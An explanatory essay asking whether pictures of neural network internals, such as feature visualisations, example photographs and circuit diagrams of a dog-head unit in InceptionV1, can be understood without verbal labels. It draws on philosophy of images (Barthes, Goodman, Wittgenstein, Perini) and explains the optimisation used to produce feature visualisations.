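# Whether pictures and diagrams of neural network internals can be understood without verbal labels

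## The pictures, the words beside them, and the question

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers automatically, so nobody can read in the source code how a network tells a dog from a cat. Interpretability researchers try to find out by measuring what happens inside the network while it processes an input, then looking for a way to show the measurements to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes both plots and descriptions in ordinary language among the ways of doing this. In practice, a picture nearly always comes with words.

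In an example from Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a researcher who asks which parts of a network responded to a photograph normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which is no use even to an expert. Once somebody attaches a synthetic picture to each neuron, the answer becomes "the floppy ear detector fired". The picture gets the credit, but the better answer is an English phrase. The example leaves open whether the picture would have been enough without the words "floppy ear".

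### Units, activations and features

An image network works in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. An active neuron raises a later neuron's total if the weight between them is positive (excitation) and lowers it if the weight is negative (inhibition). Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. This creates many copies of one detector, which together are called a channel. A unit is a single neuron or channel, and its activation is a number for each input.

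The running example is a dog-head unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, so it is unsurprising that many units in the network relate to dogs. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks whether unit 4b:409, which fires for photographs of dogs, is a dog head detector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a dog-head unit in the same network as "pose-invariant", meaning that it fires whichever way the dog is facing.

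A unit's feature is the property of the input that the unit responds to, here supposedly dog heads. Researchers disagree about whether people must be able to put a feature into words. The glossary of *Zoom In* requires this of a "meaningful feature", which it defines as one that genuinely responds to an "articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Barez and colleagues don't require it of a "concept", a related term they define as a distinct, reusable piece of information which "need not admit a natural human description". If they are right, a network could contain features that people can show in pictures but have no name for.

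Some units respond to several features. The InceptionV1 unit 4e:55, for example, fires for cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. Researchers often deal with this by studying directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer, and it may match one feature cleanly even when no single unit does.

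A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. In slightly simplified notation, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, take the activations of a layer as a list of numbers x and approximate it by

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

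F is the size of the dictionary, each d_i is a direction, and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i in the input x. Training adjusts b, d, e and c to jointly reduce the squared difference between x and its approximation and a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty drives most of the f_i to zero, so each input is approximated by a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or a piece of one).

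Researchers applied SAEs first to language models and later to vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that the features SAEs recover from vision models correspond to object parts, textures and attributes. "Dog heads" would then be an entry in an SAE's dictionary rather than a channel in a layer, but the pictures researchers make of it are the same.

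### Three pictures of a dog-head unit

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image. A computer starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the chosen unit's activation. For the dog-head unit, the result has a snout, eyes and fur in an arrangement that no dog could have. Olah and colleagues concede this but still find the image very informative. Its label would be "dog heads" or, more fully, "pose-invariant dog head detector".

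Example images are real photographs from a dataset, usually the ones that activate the unit most strongly. For this unit they would be dogs, seen from various sides. A photograph usually shows several things, so it can be unclear which of them the unit responds to. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the example of a unit whose strongest photographs all show a dog and a tennis ball. The unit could be responding to the dog, the ball or both. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) had raised the same difficulty in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, writing that one would like to know what the top images have in common but cannot easily tell by inspection which part of an image matters. Researchers therefore add heatmaps, which are overlays that mark the regions of a photograph that drive the activation. On the dog-head unit's photographs, a heatmap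 would be bright over the heads and dim over the bodies, the grass and the ball. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) show people one synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together for each feature. The label for the whole panel would again be "dog heads".

In a circuit diagram, the nodes are units or features, and the edges are the influences between them. The dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues draw has two mirrored chains of units running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each chain inhibits the other, and both excite a final unit that fires for heads facing either way. Each edge stands for a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so an enlarged edge can show where the earlier unit has to fire. For instance, a head excites a unit for a head with a neck only if the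 head is on the correct side. Labels would name single nodes ("dog head, facing left") and also the pattern as a whole, which *Zoom In* calls "unioning over cases". Attribution graphs are a newer, related kind of diagram that traces a single output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a directed graph of the features causally responsible for that output.

Researchers often draw each node in a circuit diagram as a feature visualisation. Olah calls these small images "variable names" for neurons, more memorable and more informative than an address like 4b:409. Programmers use words as variable names, but here pictures serve the same purpose, so removing all the text from a circuit diagram may still leave names in it.

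### Labels, legends and conventions

The words around a picture do two different jobs, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. A label tells the reader what a feature responds to or does. A legend tells the reader what the marks in the picture stand for. (Machine learning also uses "label" for the category attached to a training photograph, which is another matter.)

One figure from Templeton and colleagues has both a label and a legend. It shows snippets of text on which a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet fires, with some words highlighted. The label is "Golden Gate Bridge", and the legend explains that white means no activation and orange means the strongest activation. A reader with only the legend can interpret the highlighting but has to work out the topic from the snippets, which is easy in this case. A reader with only the label knows the topic but has to guess whether orange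 marks the words that activate the feature or the words that suppress it.

Legends matter more as pictures get more abstract. In *Visualizing Weights*, an article on displaying the connections between units, a grid of coloured squares represents weights. The red, green and blue in each square show three separate groups of weights that a mathematical method extracted, which a reader could not guess from the colours alone. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, explains the vertical lines in one of its circuit viewers as channels that run into and out of a neuron, and shows automatically generated labels beside the neurons. The explanation of the lines is a legend, and it would still be true if every label were wrong.

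Some of the conventions, or shared rules, for reading a picture never appear in a legend. The photographs in an example grid are normally the ones that activate the unit most strongly, out of a range from strong to weak. A specialist knows this without a caption, but a newcomer may take nine perfect dog portraits for a fair sample of what makes the unit fire.

### A short history

The synthetic image, as it is now described, is the oldest of these ideas. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues searched for the input that most excites a given unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs, and named the method "activation maximization". In *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied it to a full-sized image classifier and set the resulting images beside photographs from the dataset. *Zoom In* appeared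 in Distill in March 2020 and opened a series on circuits, which moved attention from single units to the connections between them. Some labelling was automatic by then. *Learned Features* describes Network Dissection, a 2017 method that matches units to a fixed list of concepts that people have already marked in photographs. People still had to look at images to label anything outside the list, and there were far too many. According to the same chapter, a modest set for every channel of InceptionV1 comes to more than 50,000 images. Language models are larger still, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the number of neurons as the reason for having a second language model do the labelling. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write and score a label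 for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. By mid-2024 researchers had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters, which gave them even more to label.

### What the words might be needed for

"Can people understand the pictures without labels?" is at least four questions, because a person may want to predict what the unit will do, agree with other people about it, know what kind of picture this is, or make a claim that could be false. For the dog-head unit, the answer can be different for each of these aims.

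A viewer can predict where a unit will fire without being given a label. After studying the photographs and heatmaps, the viewer sees a new photograph of a terrier on a sofa and clicks where they expect the unit to fire, in this case on the terrier's head. Colin and colleagues call a feature's score on this task its localizability. Nothing in the task requires speech, so someone who had no word for "dog" could do it.

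Three viewers might all click on the terrier's head even though one believes the unit responds to dog heads, another to snouts, and the third to the furry face of any animal. A photograph of a fox, or of a terrier with its snout behind a cushion, would reveal the disagreement, but somebody has to think of choosing it, and the obvious way to learn that it is needed is to have the viewers say what they think. Colin and colleagues therefore also measure semanticity, by having people describe the feature in their own words and checking, among other things, whether independent descriptions resemble each other. They point out that a feature can fire in a predictable place and still be hard to describe, or be easy to name and hard to point to. Shared words don't prove shared understanding either, since two people can both write "dog" when one means the head and the other the whole animal.

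A viewer also needs a legend explaining what kind of picture the image is. A person can look at the feature visualisation, think "dog heads", and be right about the feature while mistaking the image for a damaged photograph, an average of many dogs, or the network's attempt at drawing one. *Learned Features* prints two synthetic images for one InceptionV1 unit, made by the same procedure with the sign reversed. The image that maximises the unit's activation shows wheels, and the one that minimises it contains something like eyes. Labelling the contents of both images correctly would not tell a viewer which one maximises the activation.

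The remaining use for words is to make a claim that could turn out false. Olah asks how anyone knows that unit 4b:409 is not a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector of some fur texture found only on heads. These descriptions compete with "dog heads" because each one sorts all possible photographs, including those nobody has looked at, into ones that should make the unit fire and ones that should not. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues describe two ways to read a label as such a claim. It can mean that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a concept, or that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept.

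*Feature Visualization* shows how an image can suggest the wrong label for a real unit, number 143 in the layer mixed4a. The unit's single synthetic image suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. More varied synthetic images, some without eyes, suggest fur texture instead, and one of the photographs that activate the unit shows a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. The spoon shows that the label "dog heads" is wrong, but it is much less clear whether it counts against the original image, which still strongly activates the unit.

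A click can also be proved wrong, but only about one photograph at a time, because it doesn't state a general rule. A viewer who says only "it fires for things like this" hasn't said how the things must be alike, and can always reply afterwards that the spoon was like this too. Olah and colleagues set a stricter test for circuits, holding that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when someone edits its weights. It isn't obvious how to state such a prediction by pointing at pictures, though a second picture showing the expected result might be enough.

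The hardest cases are units that have no ready name. In its announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI acknowledges that some neurons may represent single concepts that humans neither understand nor have words for. Some units in InceptionV1 are a milder case. They respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smooth, blurred areas on the other, which is a decent clue to the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues say they were confused by these units at first, but now find them simple and call them high-low frequency detectors. A patient viewer might have been able to predict where such a unit fires before it had a name, but would have had a hard time telling a colleague about it.

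The practical consequences depend on which of the four uses needs words. If viewers need words only to know what kind of picture they are looking at, a one-sentence legend under each figure is enough and the labels can go. If researchers need words to make claims, a viewer may still learn a good deal about a unit from an unlabelled picture, but a researcher who wants to publish a finding about that unit has to commit to a label, and someone then has to check it.

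## Philosophical arguments about whether scientific images can stand alone

Philosophers and art historians were arguing about whether pictures need captions long before neural networks existed. Some hold that a picture settles very little until words or circumstances fix how a viewer should interpret it, while others hold that pictures can state facts, support conclusions and even serve as proofs. They disagree less than it appears, because a picture can "stand alone" by having no words beside it or, in a much stronger sense, by needing no agreed way of reading. Hardly anybody defends the stronger sense.

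A representation's vehicle is the thing on the page, such as ink, pixels or letters, and its content is what it represents. Being able to put all of a picture's content into words doesn't settle whether the picture needs words beside it, because that is a question about vehicles. For example, someone could write out a road map as thousands of sentences, but drivers can use the map without them.

### Captions, codes and a boxer

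The French critic Roland Barthes, in *Rhetoric of the Image* (1964), analyses an advertisement for Panzani pasta that shows packets, a tin and fresh vegetables spilling out of a string bag. He finds three messages in it: the printed words, a set of cultural associations (the tomato, the pepper and the colours suggest Italy, at least to the French), and the plain photograph of recognisable objects. He argues that every image has many possible meanings, among which a viewer can choose, and that every society develops techniques for limiting the choice. The caption is one such technique, and he calls its effect anchorage. When an advertisement shows a plateful of something hard to identify, the caption "rice and tuna fish with mushrooms" lets the viewer recognise what is on the plate. The caption "dog heads" under nine photographs likewise limits how a viewer interprets them.

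Barthes's premises support the conclusion that a viewer needs some outside help to arrive at one particular meaning, but not that the help must come from words. He calls language only "one of these techniques", and a heatmap is another, since it can direct the viewer's eye to a dog's head without naming it. He also observes that words accompany every image in mass communication, but this shows only that using them is customary.

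Barthes also has reservations about captions. He describes anchorage as selective and even repressive, because the text steers the reader towards a meaning chosen in advance. Another of his essays, *The Photographic Message*, mentions a press photograph of Elizabeth and Philip leaving a plane, under a headline claiming that their faces prove how near to death they were. When the photographer took it, neither yet knew about the accident they had escaped. The fear that readers saw in the faces came from the headline. A wrong label could have the same effect on how people see the dog photographs. A viewer who hears that the unit responds to grass may well start noticing how green they all are.

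Barthes thinks people can read photographs almost without training. He calls the photograph a message without a code, because a viewer needs only ordinary perception and some very basic knowledge, such as what a tomato is and what an image is (which he thinks children learn at about four). A drawing has a code, since it follows rules such as those of perspective, leaves things out, and takes learning to read. On this view a newcomer can read each photograph in the dog grid but not a circuit diagram. The grid as a whole is a mixed case, because the photographs have no code but their selection follows a rule. A feature visualisation fits neither description, because no camera recorded it and nobody drew it. Fabian Offert and Peter Bell, who study these images from the humanities, argue that the visualisations themselves need interpretation.

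In the same pair of essays, Barthes draws on hypotheses of the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Jean Piaget to suggest something more radical, that people never perceive without categorising and that a photograph is therefore "only perceived verbalized". If so, hiding the printed label would achieve little, because the viewer would silently supply "dog". He presents this as a hypothesis, and the step from categorising to verbalising is doubtful. In the 1960s Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons, which have no word for people, to peck when a photograph contained people.

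The art historian Ernst Gombrich (1972), in *The Visual Image*, treats pictures as a symbolic system whose meaning depends heavily on the viewer's experience and knowledge. He says the chance of reading a picture correctly depends on the code, the caption and the context. If changing any of these can change how the same picture is read, the picture alone does not determine its reading. One of his examples is a picture of a dog. In an art book, the words "E. Landseer" underneath name the painter, while in a child's first reading book the word underneath would name the animal. The caption is therefore not enough either, because the reader needs the context to know what sort of thing it names. The caption "Dog heads" under a synthetic image is ambiguous in the same way until a legend explains what it refers to.

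Gombrich also discusses the plaque that NASA fixed to the Pioneer 10 spacecraft in the hope that intelligent aliens might decode it. The plaque uses an arrow to show the craft's path, and he points out that an arrow indicates direction only to creatures who have had something like bows and arrows. The same point applies to diagrams of neural network circuits, which often draw their edges as arrows.

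In a note in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. Somebody could use it to show a pupil how to stand, how not to stand, or how a certain man once stood. The picture is the same in each case, so nothing in it can determine which use is meant. A sharper drawing would be just as ambiguous. The sign-reversed pair of InceptionV1 images in *Learned Features* is a real example of this ambiguity.

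A coach can resolve the ambiguity of the boxer picture without words by shaking his head or by drawing a red slash across the page, a convention familiar from no-smoking signs. Wittgenstein thought words could be misunderstood too. In the same book, he imagines a teacher who points at two nuts and says "that is called two", and a pupil who takes "two" to be the name of this particular group of nuts. So we can't conclude from his argument that words succeed where pictures fail. His argument also leaves a role for resemblance. Kristóf Nyíri maintains that both convention and resemblance figure in Wittgenstein's thinking about pictures, early and late. In the boxer example, the pupil relies on resemblance to see which stance is meant and on convention to know whether to copy it.

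### What a sample is a sample of

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the account that fits example images best. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he considers the small pieces of cloth that a tailor shows to customers. A swatch is a sample of a colour, a weave and a pattern. It also has a size, a shape and an age, and it is not a sample of those. Goodman calls the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of exemplification, and defines it as possession plus reference: the swatch has to have the property, and it has to refer to it. The argument runs:

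1. A sample has indefinitely many properties.
2. It exemplifies only some of them.
3. Possession can't determine which, because the sample possesses them all.
4. So something other than the sample's own properties determines which ones it exemplifies.

Goodman illustrates the point in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) with the story of Mrs Tricias, who orders upholstery fabric and insists that it be exactly like the sample. The shop delivers several hundred little pieces with zigzag edges. Later she picks out a cupcake at a bakery and orders enough for fifty guests. The baker's husband runs the fabric shop and has warned his wife about this customer, so the baker sends a single enormous cake.

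The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny, but its conclusion doesn't specify what the "something" is. In a tailor's shop, it is the practice of the trade, which customers learn by buying clothes. The words Mrs Tricias used made things worse. Goodman doesn't require words in principle, either. He says that samples exemplify "labels", but he uses the term much more broadly than for verbal labels, to include pictures and gestures. He explicitly allows a sample to exemplify a property that nobody has named.

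Suppose a researcher shows a viewer nine photographs of dogs on grass. All contain a dog, a head, a snout, fur, four legs, grass, a green lower half, daylight and an animal near the centre. If the researcher explains in a legend that these images activate a neural network unit most strongly, the viewer knows to look for whatever drives the activation. This more or less rules out irrelevant details such as the file format and the photographer's name, but it doesn't rule out any of the features listed above.

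Tailors decide among themselves what a swatch is a sample of, so a confused customer can ask one. In the dog grid, by contrast, nobody decided what the unit responds to, because training set the weights, and the researcher may be as unsure as the viewer. Convention tells viewers that the photographs are meant to show what the unit responds to, but what that is depends on the network. Textor (2008) finds several flaws in Goodman's account and proposes an alternative inspired by Paul Grice's work on communication. An account based on what a communicator is trying to convey suits the tailor well, but in the dog grid it can explain only why the researcher is showing the photographs, since the unit isn't trying to convey anything.

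Contrasting photographs can go surprisingly far towards an answer. If the unit fires for a dog on a sofa and stays quiet for an empty lawn, grass is out. To see how much work such contrasts can do, take a list of ten candidate properties, and assume that the unit fires exactly when an image has every property in some subset S of the list. There are

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible subsets. Nine photographs that have all ten properties eliminate none of them, and neither would nine thousand. Ten further photographs, each lacking exactly one property, identify S completely, because the unit stops firing if and only if the missing property belongs to S. Each property added to the list doubles the number of possibilities but costs only one more photograph.

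A viewer can learn from photographs that a unit responds to dogs without reading a sentence that says so. The viewer has to know which photographs made the unit fire, but a layout can show that. In the 1960s, the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a set of puzzles in which six drawings on the left share a property that the six on the right lack. Once people understand the layout, they can solve many of the puzzles by looking.

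However, the calculation assumes that properties can be separated, and a photographer can't remove a dog's head and leave the snout. It also assumes that a unit fires only when all the listed properties are present, which isn't true of many units. The unit that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars would pass every test on a list of feline properties, and researchers would discover its response to cars only if somebody included a car. The most serious problem is that somebody has to draw up the list, and no one studying the fur unit in *Feature Visualization* would have thought to include spoons.

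Goodman had already found a general form of this difficulty. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Likewise, every photograph that fits "dog heads" so far also fits "dog heads, and from next year lighthouses". Goodman argued that people ignore such rules because "green" has a long record of use in successful generalisations and "grue" has none. Language therefore does matter here, because a viewer's existing vocabulary affects which rules seem worth considering. Goodman's problem also means that a viewer can generalise wrongly from a perfectly clear photograph, with or without a label.

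Words can distinguish two properties that apply to exactly the same possible images, as "three-sided" and "three-cornered" do for triangles, but photographs never can. This limit does not make it harder to predict what a unit will do, since both descriptions lead to the same predictions. It matters only to someone who wants to know which property the network computes, and they will have to look at the weights.

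### Pictures that can be true

Philosophers have traditionally regarded argument as a matter of language. On this view, according to a book review of Nicola Mößner's *Visual Representations in Science*, an image can work as an argument only if somebody can express it in words. The review cites the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought the truth of pictures comes down to the truth of sentences. His example is a picture of Cologne Cathedral. Unless viewers know what the picture is meant to represent, they have nothing to compare it with. Once they do know, Frege thinks, truth or falsity belongs to the sentence "this picture corresponds to Cologne Cathedral".

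Laura Perini, in *The Truth in Pictures* (2005), argues in the other direction:

1. The parts of an argument have to be capable of truth or falsity.
2. Scientific figures are genuine parts of scientific arguments.
3. So scientific figures are capable of truth or falsity.

Somebody who agrees with Frege will reject the second premise, so Perini also defends the conclusion directly. She uses Goodman's analysis of symbol systems together with the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed how to define the truth of a whole expression from what its parts stand for. The method is easy to apply to a circuit diagram. If each node stands for a unit and a red edge stands for inhibition, then

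$$a \xrightarrow{\text{red}} b \ \text{ is true if and only if } \ w_{ab} < 0,$$

where w_ab is the weight from unit a to unit b. A reader can look up the weight and find that the diagram is wrong. This answers Frege as far as such diagrams are concerned, because the rule supplies the comparison he thought was missing. Somebody may first have learned the rule from an English legend, but a fluent reader relies on the rule, and the diagram would be just as false on a page with no English on it.

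It is less clear that a feature visualisation is true or false in this way. Perini (2012), in *Truth-bearers or Truth-makers?*, describes two roles a picture might have. It might convey something true or false, as a claim does, or it might be an object that makes statements true or false without being either itself, like a scientific model. The synthetic dog fits the second role. When somebody feeds the image to the network, the unit fires, which makes the statement "this input strongly activates the unit" true. The spoon that refuted the label "dog heads" therefore does not refute the synthetic image, because the image makes no claim.

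If a figure can contribute to an argument in the second role, however, the first premise is too strong. Structural formulas in organic chemistry are a plausible example. Chemists reason with them much as they would with a physical model, turning them around to see which parts get in each other's way, and it isn't obvious that a formula asserts anything when they do this. In *Parsing pictures*, Meynell (2013) considers the project important but objects to a different part of the argument, the conventionalism that Perini takes from Goodman. Conventionalism is most convincing for circuit diagrams, where red could just as well have meant excitation, and least convincing for photographs, since a photograph of a terrier looks like a terrier without anyone having to agree that it should.

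A figure can be good evidence however that dispute is resolved. In *Visual Representations and Confirmation* (2005), Perini argues that a figure's visual format contributes to the support it gives a conclusion. For example, if nine heatmaps placed side by side are each bright over a dog's head, a viewer sees the agreement immediately, but would take longer to find it in nine tables of pixel coordinates.

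### Reasoning on the page

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, the cognitive scientists Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon (1987) gave a precise meaning to the idea of seeing something at a glance. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. A diagram can contain the same information as a list of sentences and be much easier to use.

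Larkin and Simon's first example is a mechanics problem with two weights, three pulleys and some ropes, all at rest, in which the first weight is 1 and the second has to be found. They model two problem solvers. One has the facts as a list of statements, such as "weight W1 hangs from rope Rp", and the other has the same facts arranged by location, as in a sketch. Both use the same four rules of physics and go through the same seven steps. The first weight puts a tension of 1 in its rope. That rope passes over a pulley, which has a tension of 1 on each side and so hangs from a rope with a tension of 2. This rope runs on around the other two pulleys, and the last of these has a tension of 2 on each side, so it pulls with 4. The second weight hangs from this pulley and from the far end of the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5. The solver with the list has to check items on it 138 times, while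 the solver with the sketch finds the facts for each step at one spot or right next to it, with never more than two neighbouring places to try.

These numbers come from a formal model rather than from timing people, although Larkin and Simon remark that everyone they observed drew a sketch. They also note that the sketch removes the need for labels. Similarly, a person can construct a geometry proof by marking equal sides and angles on an unlabelled figure, and needs labels only to write the proof out in the conventional form.

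This supports doing without only one kind of label. The labels in the pulley problem are names such as W1 and Rp, which carry no information about the objects and only show that two statements concern the same one, so a position on the page can replace them. The equivalent in a circuit diagram is an address like 4b:409. A label such as "Dog head, facing left" instead describes what the unit responds to, which a position on the page cannot convey. Drew McDermott proposed a test for AI programs that depends on this difference, in which one replaces the meaningful names with arbitrary ones and looks at what is left.

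The notion of equivalence also fits the dog-head unit badly. Waszek (2024), in *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?*, traces the notion to a 1970s debate over whether people have image-like mental representations, and compares it to encoding the same data in a computer in several ways. The nine photographs and the label "dog heads" aren't the same data. Nobody could reconstruct the photographs from the label, and the label covers millions of photographs that aren't in the grid. For this pair, which information the viewer needs matters more than which is easier to use.

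Larkin and Simon conclude that diagrams are useful only to people who know the procedures for using them. A chess expert sees an open file, a run of empty squares leading towards the opponent, where a beginner sees some empty squares. Physics professors complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams. Larkin and Simon's explanation is that students who haven't learned to make inferences from a diagram get nothing out of it. Newcomers to attribution graphs presumably also need to learn how to make inferences from them before they find them useful.

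Reasoning with diagrams can also be fully rigorous. Logicians had mostly regarded diagrams as aids to discovery that did not belong in a proper proof. Sun-Joo Shin's *The Logical Status of Diagrams* (1994) gave exact rules for which marks are allowed in Venn diagrams, what they mean and how a reasoner may change them. To state that all spaniels are dogs, the reasoner draws overlapping circles for spaniels and dogs and shades the part of the spaniel circle outside the dog circle to show that it is empty. To state that all dogs are mammals, the reasoner adds an overlapping circle for mammals and shades the part of the dog circle outside it. The part of the spaniel circle outside the mammal circle is now completely shaded, so the diagram already shows that all spaniels are mammals.

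Shin proved that her system of Venn diagrams is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true diagrams to a false one, and complete, meaning that they can reach every valid conclusion the system can express. The proof shows that valid reasoning does not have to take place in sentences. However, the diagrams can express only which things have which properties, not relations such as "a excites b". Reading them also depends entirely on explicit conventions. Shading means that a region is empty, but someone who had never seen a Venn diagram might well guess that it means the region is full.

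The philosopher William Bechtel and his colleagues have studied how biologists use less formal diagrams. One of their favourite examples is the daily clock in fruit flies, in which a gene leads the cell to make a protein, the protein builds up and shuts the gene off, and the gene starts again once the protein breaks down. Explaining a mechanism means showing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Sentences have to describe the loop one step at a time, while a diagram can show all of it at once, and the biologist can trace around it and imagine what would happen if one step slowed down. Bechtel and colleagues conclude that biologists think with diagrams and don't just use them to decorate an explanation given in the text. That seems right, but these diagrams are full of words, such as the names of the gene and the protein, and readers have to learn that pointed arrows mean activation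 and blunt bars mean inhibition. The argument shows that text can't easily replace the diagrams, but it doesn't settle whether they could be understood without labels.

### Why people believe figures

A picture can also persuade people who don't understand it. In the 1986 essay *Visualization and Cognition*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour argues that what he calls inscriptions, such as graphs, maps, tables and photographs, play a large part in how scientists win disputes. Inscriptions are flat, and people can move them without altering them, enlarge them, lay them over one another and paste them into an article. A scientist can use them to gather a lot of evidence in one place, and anyone who doubts it has to go back through the instruments that produced it, which is expensive. Latour concludes that a figure gets much of its authority from the work that produced it and from the difficulty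 of challenging it.

This is a persuasive account of why people believe figures, but belief and understanding don't always go together. The synthetic dog looks like something the researcher found inside the network, and it doesn't show the many decisions that went into producing it. A reader who wants to dispute it needs the model, the code and some computing time. Removing the label wouldn't change this, and might even make the picture look more like raw evidence.

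### Conventions or words

We can test whether an argument establishes a need for words by replacing the words with something else. The boxing coach can shake his head, Mrs Tricias could have pointed at a finished sofa, and a teacher could convey what shading means in a Venn diagram by drawing the diagrams for collections of objects on a table. In each case the picture works without words but still needs an agreed way of reading it. Gombrich, Wittgenstein and Goodman therefore establish a need for conventions. The opposing arguments also assume conventions, in the form of Perini's rules of reference, Shin's rules of inference or the procedures that Larkin and Simon's solver already knows. In interpretability, a legend can usually state these conventions.

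It is much harder to show that words are necessary. The phrase "dog heads" is general, since it covers photographs that nobody has looked at, but Shin's diagrams can also express general claims. One circle can represent the images that strongly activate the unit, and another can represent images of dog heads. Shading every region that lies inside only one of the circles then means that the unit fires strongly on all dog heads and on nothing else.

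The reader still has to be shown which circle is which. An experimenter can identify the first circle by running the network. The second can be labeled "dog heads" or shown with photographs of dog heads, but the photographs have the same problem as the tailor's swatch, because they also show snouts and fur and the reader can't tell which feature is meant. The words work better because English speakers already agree closely enough on how to apply "dog head" to a photograph they have never seen. That agreement is also a convention, but one that nearly every reader knows before opening the article. None of these arguments shows that only a word could do this job. People who had sorted enough photographs together might manage with a symbol and their shared training, and researchers who find a unit with no ready name have to do something similar. For example, the phrase "high-low frequency detector"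 would have meant little to anyone who had not seen the pictures.

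## How feature visualisations are made, and what the finished picture leaves out

A program computes a feature visualisation, and the person running the program decides what counts as a good result. Because the image is neither a photograph nor a drawing, much of what a viewer would need to know to read it is found in the procedure that produced it.

### From noise to a picture

The program starts from random noise. At each step it works out, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the activation of the chosen unit, say the dog-head unit, would rise if that value rose slightly. These numbers make up the gradient. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so its gradient has 150,528 numbers. The program nudges every value in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. (In training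 it is the other way round: the images stay fixed and the weights change.)

According to *Feature Visualization*, a program that does only this produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns instead of a dog, even though the unit responds strongly to it. Adjusting the size of the nudges doesn't help. Very long runs bring out some of what the unit actually detects, but the fine patterns still dominate. They seem to arise partly because some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

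Researchers therefore maximise something more complicated than the activation. The main options fit into one formula:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,a\big(t(g(\theta))\big)\,\big] \;-\; \lambda\, R\big(g(\theta)\big) \Big), \qquad x^{*} = g(\theta^{*})$$

The finished picture is x*, θ is the list of numbers that the program adjusts, and g turns those numbers into an image. In the simplest case, θ is the pixel values and g leaves them unchanged. The function a gives the activation of the chosen unit, t is a small random shift, rotation or change of size, and E is the average over many such changes. R penalises images that look unnatural by some measure, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Few methods use all of these terms.

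A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. An invented unit shows what it does. Suppose the unit looks at four pixels in a row, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes

$$a = 2p_1 - p_2 + 2p_3 - p_4.$$

Without a penalty, the best input is the striped pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, which gives an activation of 4, compared with 2 for plain white. If the penalty is 1.5 times the total variation, the stripes, which change by 1 three times, score only 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. Plain white has no changes, so it keeps its score of 2 and becomes the best input. The feature visualisation of the same unit therefore shows stripes without the penalty and a white patch with it. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same brightness p, so the unit computes roughly 2p. "Brightness" therefore describes its behaviour on photographs well and "stripes"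 describes it badly, although stripes activate it most.

The random shifts and rotations also help suppress these fine patterns. A pattern that must line up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect when the image moves a few pixels, but a snout does not. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program ran for 2,560 steps. At each step it padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

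To make these images, the program also adjusted the strengths of waves that add up to an image, from coarse to fine, instead of adjusting pixels directly. The waves were scaled so that the fine ones had no advantage, and colours were treated in a similar way. Describing the image this way doesn't change which images are best, but it can change which of many good images the program reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert weren't sure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a kind of penalty.

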